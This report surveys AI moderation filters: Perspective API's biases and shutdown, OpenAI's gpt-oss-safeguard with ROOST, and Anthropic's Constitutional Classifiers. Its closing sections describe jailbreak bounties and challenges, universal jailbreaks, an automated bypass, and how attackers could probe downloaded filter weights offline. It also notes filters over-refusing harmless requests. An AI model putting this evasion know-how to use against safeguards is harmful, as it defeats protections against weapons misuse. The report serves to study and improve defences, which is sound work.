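Developers used Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to check the finished model's output for toxicity. Suppose it wrongly rates harmless posts in African-American English as toxic. Filtering then removes thousands of these posts, and the model becomes worse at interpreting the dialect and rarely writes it. When Perspective rates the model's output, it flags little as toxic, so the model scores well. The missing dialect doesn't hurt the score and may even improve it.

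In an interview with Tech Brew, Vasserman warned that a filter that removes too much toxic text also removes ordinary discussion of groups that people often harass online. A model trained on what remains may treat a word like "Muslim" as toxic. She also described Perspective as the standard way to measure a model's toxicity, which makes the damage harder to notice.

Hartmann and colleagues found the same circularity in research on classifiers. Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained new classifiers on those labels and compared the classifiers' results with Perspective's. A classifier that reproduced Perspective's mistakes would do better on such a test than one that corrected them.

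The mechanism is plausible, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature review. They don't estimate how much of any model's behaviour the loop explains. Publishing Perspective's weights would not have removed the circularity, because using the same classifier to filter and to evaluate the results misses the same errors both times, even if the classifier is open. The remedy is to evaluate the results independently, preferably with human judgements.

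### What Perspective did well

In 2017, a small news site's realistic alternatives to Perspective were human moderators and lists of banned words. OODA Loop notes that YouTube and Facebook were already building their own classifiers, while anyone could use Perspective. Few research groups could have paid a commercial service to score millions of comments, so some of the 241 papers would probably not exist without a free tool.

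Perspective also outperformed the classifiers that academics had built. The best evidence is *HateDay* (2024), which tested detection models on a random sample of 240,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, in eight languages and four countries. Random samples are a hard test because hate speech is rare in them and offensive language that isn't hateful is common. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective detected hate speech very poorly on this test, but still did better than the academic models. A researcher who chose an open academic classifier over Perspective for the sake of transparency could have ended up with worse measurements.

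Jigsaw was also more open than most of its competitors. Its *Research* page lists public datasets, papers and code, and one of its public competitions drew about 4,500 teams. Jigsaw partly documented the model's architecture and ran a competition on reducing the bias it had found in its own tool. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is partly why Perspective's failures are so well documented. They caution that the amount of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than tools nobody can inspect.

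This gives other companies a reason not to document their filters, because a company that publishes nothing is harder to criticise. Ganguli and colleagues had described a similar worry at Anthropic about bad press.

### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a replacement from Perspective's failures. The first five requirements in the table are technical, and the rest concern governance.

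| Requirement | What a successor should do | The problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a version that researchers can cite and use again | Scores changed without notice |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying | Papers used a toxicity score to measure hate speech and incivility |
| Contextuality | Accept information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Replies to hate looked like hate |
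| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree | Scores reflected the model's confidence on an artificial mix of comments |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report the results separately | Quality varied widely between languages |
| Independence | Stay open-source, free of any single company and separate from what it grades | One company controlled the tool, which both filtered and graded |
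| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to audit | Outsiders could not trace biases |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities it affects and record their disagreements | A single label hid disagreement |
| Accountability | Let independent auditors publish faults, and publish the fixes | Systematic errors escaped detection |
| Sustainability | Spread funding across several institutions | One funder's exit ended the service |

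Some of the requirements are hard to reconcile. A filter may need information about the speaker to tell a reclaimed slur from an attack, and auditors may need to know who labelled the data to explain a bias. Both add to the personal information the operator holds, often about people who already face abuse. Hartmann and colleagues recognise the conflict but leave whoever builds the successor to resolve it.

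They conclude that no available classifier, open or closed, meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Detoxify, which they call the most used open alternative, covers seven languages. It was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it inherited Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation endpoint uses a single model name, even though the model behind it may change. Llama Guard takes its definition from a written policy, so its results depend on the policy's wording, and researchers rarely keep track of versions of that wording.

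This judgement seems too strict about Llama Guard's reproducibility. Anyone can keep a copy of its weights and publish the exact policy used, which was never possible with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues themselves recommend open-weight models with clear versioning until a successor exists. They based their assessment on documentation, without testing the alternatives. Validity takes more work, because someone has to check each policy against human judgements before using the filter to measure anything.

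### Why nobody built a replacement

Researchers knew about Perspective's problems for years and had the technical skills to build something else. Rieder and Skop put Jigsaw's staff at only about 50 people, though the unit could also use Google's data centres and comment data from its partners.

Hartmann and colleagues identify money as one obstacle. A filter needs new data and tests for as long as slurs and coded language keep changing, but research grants last only a few years. They don't estimate what a successor would cost. They also blame the way academics award credit. Hiring committees and conferences reward new models and results, and tend to treat labelling data or maintaining a shared tool as a service to others. A young researcher who spent three years maintaining a toxicity classifier might have little to show for it when applying for a job.

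These explanations are based more on argument than on measurement, but they fit what happened to the open projects from 2023, which published their code and data and then had nobody to maintain them. Perspective probably made the problem worse, because few funders had a reason to pay for an alternative while a free service worked well enough.

Companies had a similar problem. Engineers who moderate platforms had to rebuild the same tools at each new employer because they had no reliable open-source components, according to Platformer's article on the launch of ROOST, *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding*.

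Shared ownership has worked for related tools. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, and transferred it to MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives each test in its open evaluation software a version number, which changes whenever an edit would make new results incomparable with old ones. Neither project had to keep a toxicity classifier up to date, so they are more useful as examples of how to govern a successor to Perspective API than of how to fund one.

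### What will remain after the shutdown

Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective and released the scores. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they submitted about 6.16 million records and obtained scores for 5.9 million. Most of the records that failed were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The released scores cover RealToxicityPrompts and nearly two million items from Civil Comments, among other datasets.

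The archive contains identifiers and scores but no texts, to respect the original datasets' licences and avoid spreading abusive material. Some of the posts may have since disappeared. Each record includes the time of the query because Perspective provides no version number. If Jigsaw updated the model during the three months of queries, the archive could contain scores from more than one version.

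Researchers can compare future classifiers against the archive's fixed set of scores, but they can't use it to score new text or recover the versions of Perspective that older papers used. Hartmann and colleagues want the archive used only for historical comparison, because a new classifier built to match its scores would reproduce Perspective's mistakes.

They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the labelling guidelines and the remaining data on how scores were distributed. They also asked it to fund a successor temporarily or hand the project to a group that could maintain it. Jigsaw's closure notice doesn't mention releasing the models, and Jigsaw does not appear to have replied publicly to the request by early December 2026.

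Releasing the weights would let researchers repeat measurements made with those versions and keep scoring new texts. It could also help people find wording that escapes the filter, but they have been able to look for it through the free API for years. Agreements with partners may prevent Jigsaw from publishing some of the training data, and Hartmann and colleagues ask only for what it has the right to release. With the weights but no records of who labelled the comments and what instructions they followed, researchers could study the biases in more detail but might not find their cause.

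## gpt-oss-safeguard and ROOST: a company shares part of its moderation system

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model that anyone can download and run with their own definition of harm. Researchers can keep a copy of it, which they could never do with Perspective. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the model as a research preview based on an approach the company had developed for its own products. OpenAI prepared the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that publishes free moderation software.

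### A filter that reads the policy

A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and the content to check. The model writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a label in the format the policy specifies. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger version has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and fits on one high-end graphics processor. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters in total. The licence allows commercial use and modification.

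OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which ROOST helped write, recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. A gardening forum could start with something like this:

1. A promotion is a link to something the poster sells.
2. A promotion violates this policy if it does not answer another member's question.
3. A promotion is allowed if it answers a question in the same thread.
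4. Reply with 1 for a violation or 0 for no violation, the number of the rule that applies, and a one-sentence reason.

Suppose a member asks how to keep slugs off lettuces, and another recommends copper tape, with a link to their own shop. The correct output is 0 under rule 3, because the link answers the question. If the same reply appears in a thread about pruning roses, the correct output is 1 under rule 2. The developer has to send the question along with the reply, because the model has no other access to the thread. If the forum later bans all sellers' links, it can edit two rules, and the new policy applies from the next post.

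The guide suggests adding four to six short examples close to the line between allowed and forbidden content, and avoiding words such as "usually". Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. It can also apply several policies at once, with a small but meaningful loss of accuracy. A platform with many rules may therefore have to choose between one cheaper check and several more accurate ones.

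A conventional classifier learns what forbidden posts have in common from thousands of examples that its developer has labeled according to a policy. It isn't given the policy itself, so if the policy changes, the developer has to relabel posts and retrain it. In 2023, Llama Guard already let developers edit its list of categories without retraining, but gpt-oss-safeguard is meant to follow policies on any subject, including ones unrelated to safety.

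The model's written reasoning can help a moderator find a badly worded rule. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to apply. A moderator handling an appeal should therefore check the post against the policy instead of relying on the model's explanation.

### Small filters in front of a reasoning model

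OpenAI's internal version is called Safety Reasoner. The company trained it by rewarding it for matching the correct judgements of human experts on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Changing a policy is faster than retraining a classifier. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power.

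Doing that for every message on a large platform would take too much computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that flag anything that might be relevant. Safety Reasoner then reviews only the flagged content. In some cases it runs in the background so the user doesn't have to wait, and the system can still intervene if it finds something unsafe.

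The earlier example shows why this helps. Out of one million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, a single filter caught 950 harmful messages and wrongly flagged 19,980 harmless ones. A small classifier could run first, set to catch 98% of harmful messages even though it also flags 5% of harmless ones. It would pass on 50,930 messages. If the original, more expensive filter then checks these with its usual 95% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate, it catches 931 harmful messages and wrongly flags 999 harmless ones. Precision rises from 4.5% to 48%, and the expensive filter processes only about one message in 20.

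Real gains would be smaller, because the harmless messages that the first filter wrongly flags are likely to be harder for the second to classify too. Harmful messages that the first filter misses never reach the second, so OpenAI sets its small classifiers to flag even doubtful messages.

### How accurate gpt-oss-safeguard is

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected label for every policy. The other two tests used OpenAI's public 2022 moderation dataset and ToxicChat. All figures are percentages.

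| Model | Internal test: accuracy | 2022 moderation set: F1 | ToxicChat: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

A model with an accuracy of 46.3% can be much more accurate on each individual policy. If errors on different policies are independent, a model that is right about 86% of the time on each policy will be right on all of five policies about 46% of the time. With ten policies, it would have to be right about 93% of the time on each. OpenAI doesn't report how many policies each test included, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often one will make a mistake.

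The extra training raised the larger model's accuracy by almost 14 points on the internal test, but by less than three points on each public set. The smaller model is nearly as accurate as the larger one, which helps developers with modest hardware. Safety Reasoner, the version OpenAI kept for itself, is almost six points more accurate than the larger model on the internal test.

Outsiders can't repeat the internal test without its policies and examples, but they can run the public tests with their own policies. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard*, a documentation page for software that lets developers swap one filter for another, reports an F1 of 82.5% on OpenAI's 2022 data, close to OpenAI's own figure. On OR-Bench, which consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, the model wrongly flagged 44%. Mozilla.ai lists no policy next to these scores, and a more carefully worded policy might have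 produced better ones. Still, the OR-Bench result suggests that developers who use the model to block messages automatically risk blocking harmless ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training such a classifier for complex risks. A model that reads a written policy is most useful to a developer who has clear rules but little data, or whose rules change often.

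A later test suggests that following written rules is still difficult even for much stronger models. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations, with about 20 rules per policy, and asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 systems they tested, got the whole set right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Exact matching is a severe standard here too, since with 20 rules and independent errors, 54% corresponds to about 97% accuracy on each rule. But these errors matter when a moderator has to tell a user which rule they broke.

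### Whether a filter needs to reason

Reasoning before each verdict makes a filter slower and more expensive. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested whether it also makes the filter more accurate. Earlier comparisons usually set a reasoning filter against a different model trained on different data, so they couldn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Na used a public collection of 127,465 conversations, each with labels and written reasoning that leads to them. He trained one version of a small Llama model to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to give only the labels. Both versions had the same base model, data and training schedule. Averaged over three training runs, the version with reasoning had an F1 of 81.35% on public tests and the version without it had 81.42%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On T5, an older type of model, reasoning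 lowered F1 from 80.02% to 72.97%. Na attributes part of that drop to the way T5 generates text, so the T5 result is weaker evidence.

He also trained LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that labels a message in one step. It scored 82.90%, slightly higher than the published reasoning filters he compared it with, which have one billion and three billion parameters.

Two further experiments suggest that the reasoning mostly justified a decision the model had already made. When Na had the reasoning filter redo its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. This could also happen if the reasoning were useful and reliably led to the same answer. The second experiment is more convincing. Na examined the model's internal state as it wrote and could detect the eventual verdict near the start about as confidently as at the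 end.

Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about 100 times less computation than the reasoning model. That is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the reasoning model reprocesses the whole message for every token it writes. Standard software saves the results of earlier processing, so each new token takes much less computation. The factor of 100 is a better estimate of the difference in delay, since the reasoning model has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

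The result doesn't apply directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. LeanGuard learned a fixed set of labels and can't take the gardening forum's rules as input, and Na's controlled comparison used a model with just over one billion parameters. He expects reasoning to be more useful for policies with several steps or rules that interact.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 filter can apply a custom policy with its reasoning switched on or off, and *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports mixed results from switching it on. Reasoning raised F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 on a policy for a game and from 0.86 to 0.89 on one about tax, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 on one for film and from 0.91 to 0.86 on general safety. A developer would have to test both settings on their own policy.

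Reasoning filters also perform poorly when a platform can tolerate only a few false positives. Their scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which leaves the developer little room to adjust the threshold. With false positives limited to 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful content, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning filter.

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, found the same pattern in larger models. Their company, Reflection, released Iris in November 2026 as an open-weight filter that scores 14 fixed categories in one step. On Reflection's own test, Iris had an F1 of about 89%, more than ten points ahead of both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, and used less than half the computation. The comparison favours Iris because Reflection trained it on thousands of examples labelled under the test's policy, while gpt-oss-safeguard was only given that policy in its prompt.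 But OpenAI said a trained classifier could have this advantage. Iris's training data included conversations from WildGuardMix and other public datasets, so shared data again helped a later filter.

Newer models still apply a custom policy but don't write out their reasoning. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a developer's policy and returns a score for each category in one step, fast enough for live chat. If independent tests show that the model is accurate, a small platform could change its rules whenever it wants and still choose its own score thresholds.

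### What ROOST does

ROOST launched in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* lists OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox as its founders. Khan (2025), in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter*, puts its initial funding at $27 million. ROOST grew out of a Columbia University consortium on safety tools, according to its *Meet Our Team*. ROOST's founding president is Camille François, first author on the 2025 proceedings on gaps in open safety tools.

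ROOST works mainly on the software around a filter. Discord donated ROOST's rules engine, Osprey, which checks events on a platform as they happen and acts on those that match the platform's rules. For example, a rule might hold any message that contains five links and comes from a new account. Osprey can also send ambiguous cases to gpt-oss-safeguard and record the verdict. ROOST lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users.

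Coop is a console where moderators review flagged content. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) explains that Coop began as Cove, a start-up's paid product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025, spent months rebuilding it so that organisations could run it themselves, and released a first version in February 2026. Version 1.0 followed in June, with tools for matching known child abuse images and reporting them to NCMEC, the US centre that receives such reports. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews.

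These tools partly fill the monitoring gap that François and colleagues described, at least for platforms that can see their users' messages.

ROOST also runs a model community, where developers share safety models and advice on using them. OpenAI, Roblox and the start-up Musubi have contributed models.

Organisations are using these shared tools, but adoption is hard to measure. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) describes a messaging app with a small team that pays $260 a month to run Coop, 60% less than the alternatives. In its first two weeks, Coop helped the team find 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Another organisation, unnamed, reported that switching to Coop had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. Both accounts come from ROOST, and neither includes the number of threats the platforms still miss.

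Usage figures are even less informative. By 13 September 2026, ROOST (2026) had counted 2,057 unique copiers of Coop's code but only 942 unique visitors to its page, so automated systems probably made many of the copies. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model had 5,595 downloads in the month to late August 2026. Mozilla.ai's support for the model is better evidence of outside interest, but it doesn't show that any platform relies on the model.

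Free software still takes money and time to run. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, acknowledges in *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open* that more capable systems are harder to operate and that small teams may have no engineers to respond when something breaks.

### What OpenAI shared and what it kept

| Part | Shared | Not shared |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights of gpt-oss-safeguard | Safety Reasoner and the small classifiers in front of it |
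| Policies | A sample spam policy and, from March 2026, teen-safety policies | The full internal policies |
| Data | The 2022 moderation test set, released earlier | Training data for gpt-oss-safeguard and the internal test |
| Documentation | A user guide and test scores | Error rates of Safety Reasoner in live use |

OpenAI calls gpt-oss-safeguard an implementation of its internal approach, and the model's scores differ from those of Safety Reasoner, the internal model. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* therefore overstated what OpenAI released when it presented the release as a way for anyone to examine a model that already does moderation work in important products. A researcher who finds a bias in gpt-oss-safeguard has a reason to suspect the same bias in Safety Reasoner, but can't confirm it.

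Within a week, the missing policies drew criticism from Hugging Face, which hosts the model and is a partner of ROOST. In *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee welcomed the release but pointed out that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems remained private. They wrote that transparency had reached "the technical layer, but not yet the normative one". They called for shared categories of risk, open benchmarks and public registries of safeguards, with people outside the companies involved in governing them.

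One possible reply, from ROOST's announcement, is that organisations can write their own rules instead of adopting OpenAI's. That works for a platform with experienced policy staff. It is less helpful to a small developer who doesn't know which content about eating disorders to allow, and no help to someone who wants to know whether OpenAI moderates its own users fairly. Publishing detailed rules could also help people word requests to get around them. That is a reason to withhold some of the examples, but hardly all of the policies.

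OpenAI has since closed part of the gap. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced policies on six topics:

- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals and behaviours
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods and services

Two outside groups, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on the policies, which developers can paste into gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which supports Hugging Face's argument that open weights are not enough. OpenAI also cautioned that the policies don't reflect the full extent of its internal ones. Everyone.ai had also written its own initial policy on overreliance and exclusivity, inspired partly by this work.

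In November 2026, OpenAI shared a new classifier for child abuse images and its model card, but not the weights. The classifier is free, but only to organisations that apply and can review and report what it finds. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes the model card as the first for any classifier of this kind. The card reports results by age, race and sex, including weaker performance on images of the youngest children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that safety teams need this information to use such a system well. Two of the five authors work for ROOST, which connects the classifier to Coop, but the argument is sound because a platform that knows where the classifier fails can set a sensible threshold, even if it can't inspect the weights.

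### Funders who also supply the tools

OpenAI and Google help pay for ROOST and supply models and services that work with its software. They could steer it towards tools that bring developers to their own products, or away from tests that would embarrass them. Khan raised a broader concern in 2025 that partners with competing priorities could pull the project in different directions. She also noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap were absent, which could limit ROOST's ability to set common standards. ROOST's home page now shows Microsoft, Zoom and Wikimedia among its partners, but not Meta, Reddit or Snap.

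ROOST has some protection against such influence. Its tools are open-source, so a platform can keep using and changing them even if it dislikes the project's direction. François (2025) reports in *ROOST in Review* that ROOST has set up a technical committee with members from across the field to guide its design decisions. The model community includes OpenAI's competitors, and Coop connects to tools from several companies. ROOST has also begun researching the accuracy of tools that detect child abuse images, which Google and OpenAI both offer. If it publishes unfavourable results about either company's products, that will be good evidence of independence.

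The funders still have influence over what ROOST builds next, and they have no obligation to release anything more. The worry about their influence is based on their incentives, not on a known case of interference. Coop's users also depend on companies for some of its detection. They can keep the console indefinitely, but Google can withdraw the Content Safety API that Coop connects to, as it is doing with Perspective.

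## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: the case for keeping a filter private

OpenAI published one moderation model and kept a more accurate one private. Anthropic has shared less of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has explained in two papers how it builds and tests the filters, but nobody outside the company can download a copy of them. LAION's argument for sharing safety tools is hard to apply to these filters, because a single serious failure could kill many people.

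### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules about what Claude may and may not produce. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the system, gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic uses the rules to produce training data, and the finished filter doesn't need to read them, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy each time it checks a message.

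Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite some of it in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
3. Anthropic adds harmless requests collected by contractors, so that the filter learns what ordinary use looks like.
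4. It fine-tunes Claude models on the result, one to check the user's message and one to check the reply.

The permitted categories include school chemistry and the safe storage of household chemicals. Expanding these categories was one way Anthropic reduced the number of harmless questions the filter blocked.

The output filter works while Claude is still writing. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate crosses a threshold. One high estimate is enough to end a reply, so Anthropic trains the filter increasingly on its highest estimate so far. If $s_t$ is the estimate after token $t$, the training process grades

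$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{i \le t} s_i$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the two filters together blocked 96.7%. That figure includes 1.17% of attempts in which the output filter stopped the reply only after some harmful text had already appeared.

### Two prototypes and a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype with HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). They all received the same ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field.

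None of the 113 submitted reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have put it into a product.

Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter flagged a reply. The error was in the software around the filter, so an outsider with only the filter's weights could not have found it.

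Anthropic then trained filters on a smaller, cheaper model, this time only for chemical weapons. In tests with synthetic jailbreaks, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the filters in place. The filters increased the computing needed by 23.7%. The refusal rate on real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

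These figures come from different versions of the system. Participants in the reward programme spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point rise was measured on a later version that had faced only automated tests. When Anthropic applied its improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

A public challenge in February 2025 let people attack a version that guarded against chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

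The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from a grading program whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. They illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has to complete $N$ steps in a row. If the chance of completing each step is $q$, the chance of completing the project is

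$$P = q^N$$

"Constitutional Classifiers" assumes that $q$, the chance of success at each step, is 95% with an unguarded model. For a guarded model, it starts from the results of the most successful tester and assumes that the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on the rest, where the chance of success falls to 50%. The average $q$ is then 77%, and the chance of finishing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about two in a million.

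The real reduction would probably be much smaller, because an attacker who notices a failed step can ask again. Still, the calculation shows how a filter that misses some harmful content can obstruct a long project. The filter offers no such protection against harms that take one reply, such as a threatening message.

### The 2026 version

The first generation of classifiers checked prompts and replies separately, and testers learned to exploit this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This worked better but used 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that needs less compute.

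In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it works) instead of its text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combined the two scores. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

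The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious flaw if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Cost is relative to the first generation.

| Design | Serious flaws | Test queries | Flaws per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter for prompt and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 0.038% | 150 |
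| The same, in two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and second classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings are clear, but there is little evidence that the final version is the most secure. Testers found one flaw in 198,000 queries, and at the two-stage design's rate they would have found one or two. The evidence that reading both sides of the conversation helps is better. Testers found eight flaws in 993,000 queries to the three designs that do this, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation.

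Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first-generation design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a toxicologist may be refused far more often than one time in 2,000. Outsiders who want to measure this have no copy of the filter to test.

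### What Anthropic published and what it kept

Anthropic published the design, training formulas and test results for its Constitutional Classifiers, along with practical advice for anyone building something similar. It also published one example set of rules, for chemical weapons. It kept the weights, the training data and its full rules for other weapons private, and it left some details of the method out of the first paper "to preserve system security".

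Another company can use this to build its own version, but it can't install Anthropic's filter in its product. It would need a capable model without refusal training to write the data. Such models are available to download, and Waibl and colleagues used one to write test prompts.

Security is only one possible reason for keeping the classifiers private. The second classifier is a modified Claude Haiku 4.5, so publishing its weights would give away much of a model that Anthropic sells. The probe works only with the activations of the Claude model it was trained on, so it is useless without that model. Anthropic could avoid both problems by training an open-weight model on the same data and publishing the result, which would leave security as the main objection.

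Anthropic has good reason to withhold the training data even if it releases the filter, because the data include detailed harmful replies about weapons.

### How a published filter helps attackers

An attacker with a copy of a filter can test prompts against it indefinitely without being noticed. Anthropic's testers took about 1,700 hours to make 198,000 attempts on the final version. At the prices in the BELLS-O comparison, checking that many short prompts with a downloaded copy of Qwen3Guard would cost less than a dollar. The attacker would still have to get a useful answer from the chatbot, but would already have prompts known to pass the filter. With the weights, the attacker can also use software to search for weak spots more efficiently than by guessing.

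A company that hosts its own filter can see failed attempts to get past it. Anthropic points out that it can watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the filter if they have found a weakness. It can also ban those users. An attacker can open new accounts, but each one takes effort and may leave evidence.

The press took up this argument after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard. *OpenAI’s new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune a week later, reported that some experts feared the models would give companies a false sense of security. A business might install the filter and consider its chatbot protected while attackers practised on an identical copy. David Krueger, a professor at the Montreal research institute Mila, said that publishing the models would make it easier to find ways around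 them "and other similar safeguards". Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too, so the release could affect companies that never installed the filter.

The concern about what attackers could do is well founded, but the article doesn't describe any attack built using the release. Two of the experts it quotes thought publication worthwhile. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term harm but stronger defences in the long term. He also thought the models would help small companies that couldn't train their own. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers might as well have tools that stop the less determined ones.

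Trager's argument is convincing for everyday misuse. For weapons, it matters how long a determined attacker needs, because an attacker who needs longer has more chances to give up or get caught. Defences have improved by this measure. Computer Weekly reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

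### How much secrecy protects

Keeping the weights private has not stopped people from finding flaws. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. On 17 February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that had also defeated Constitutional Classifiers without access to the weights. AISI works with companies to improve their defences after such findings, but a criminal who found the same weakness could sell it or post it online. Keeping the weights private would not then stop others from using it.

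At that point, the company protects users by noticing the attack and repairing the filter, which it could still do if it had published the weights. It could also still log conversations, ban accounts and update its own copy. It would lose the chance to watch attackers practise and the delay caused by their guessing. That loss matters, but it is smaller than a simple choice between open and closed suggests.

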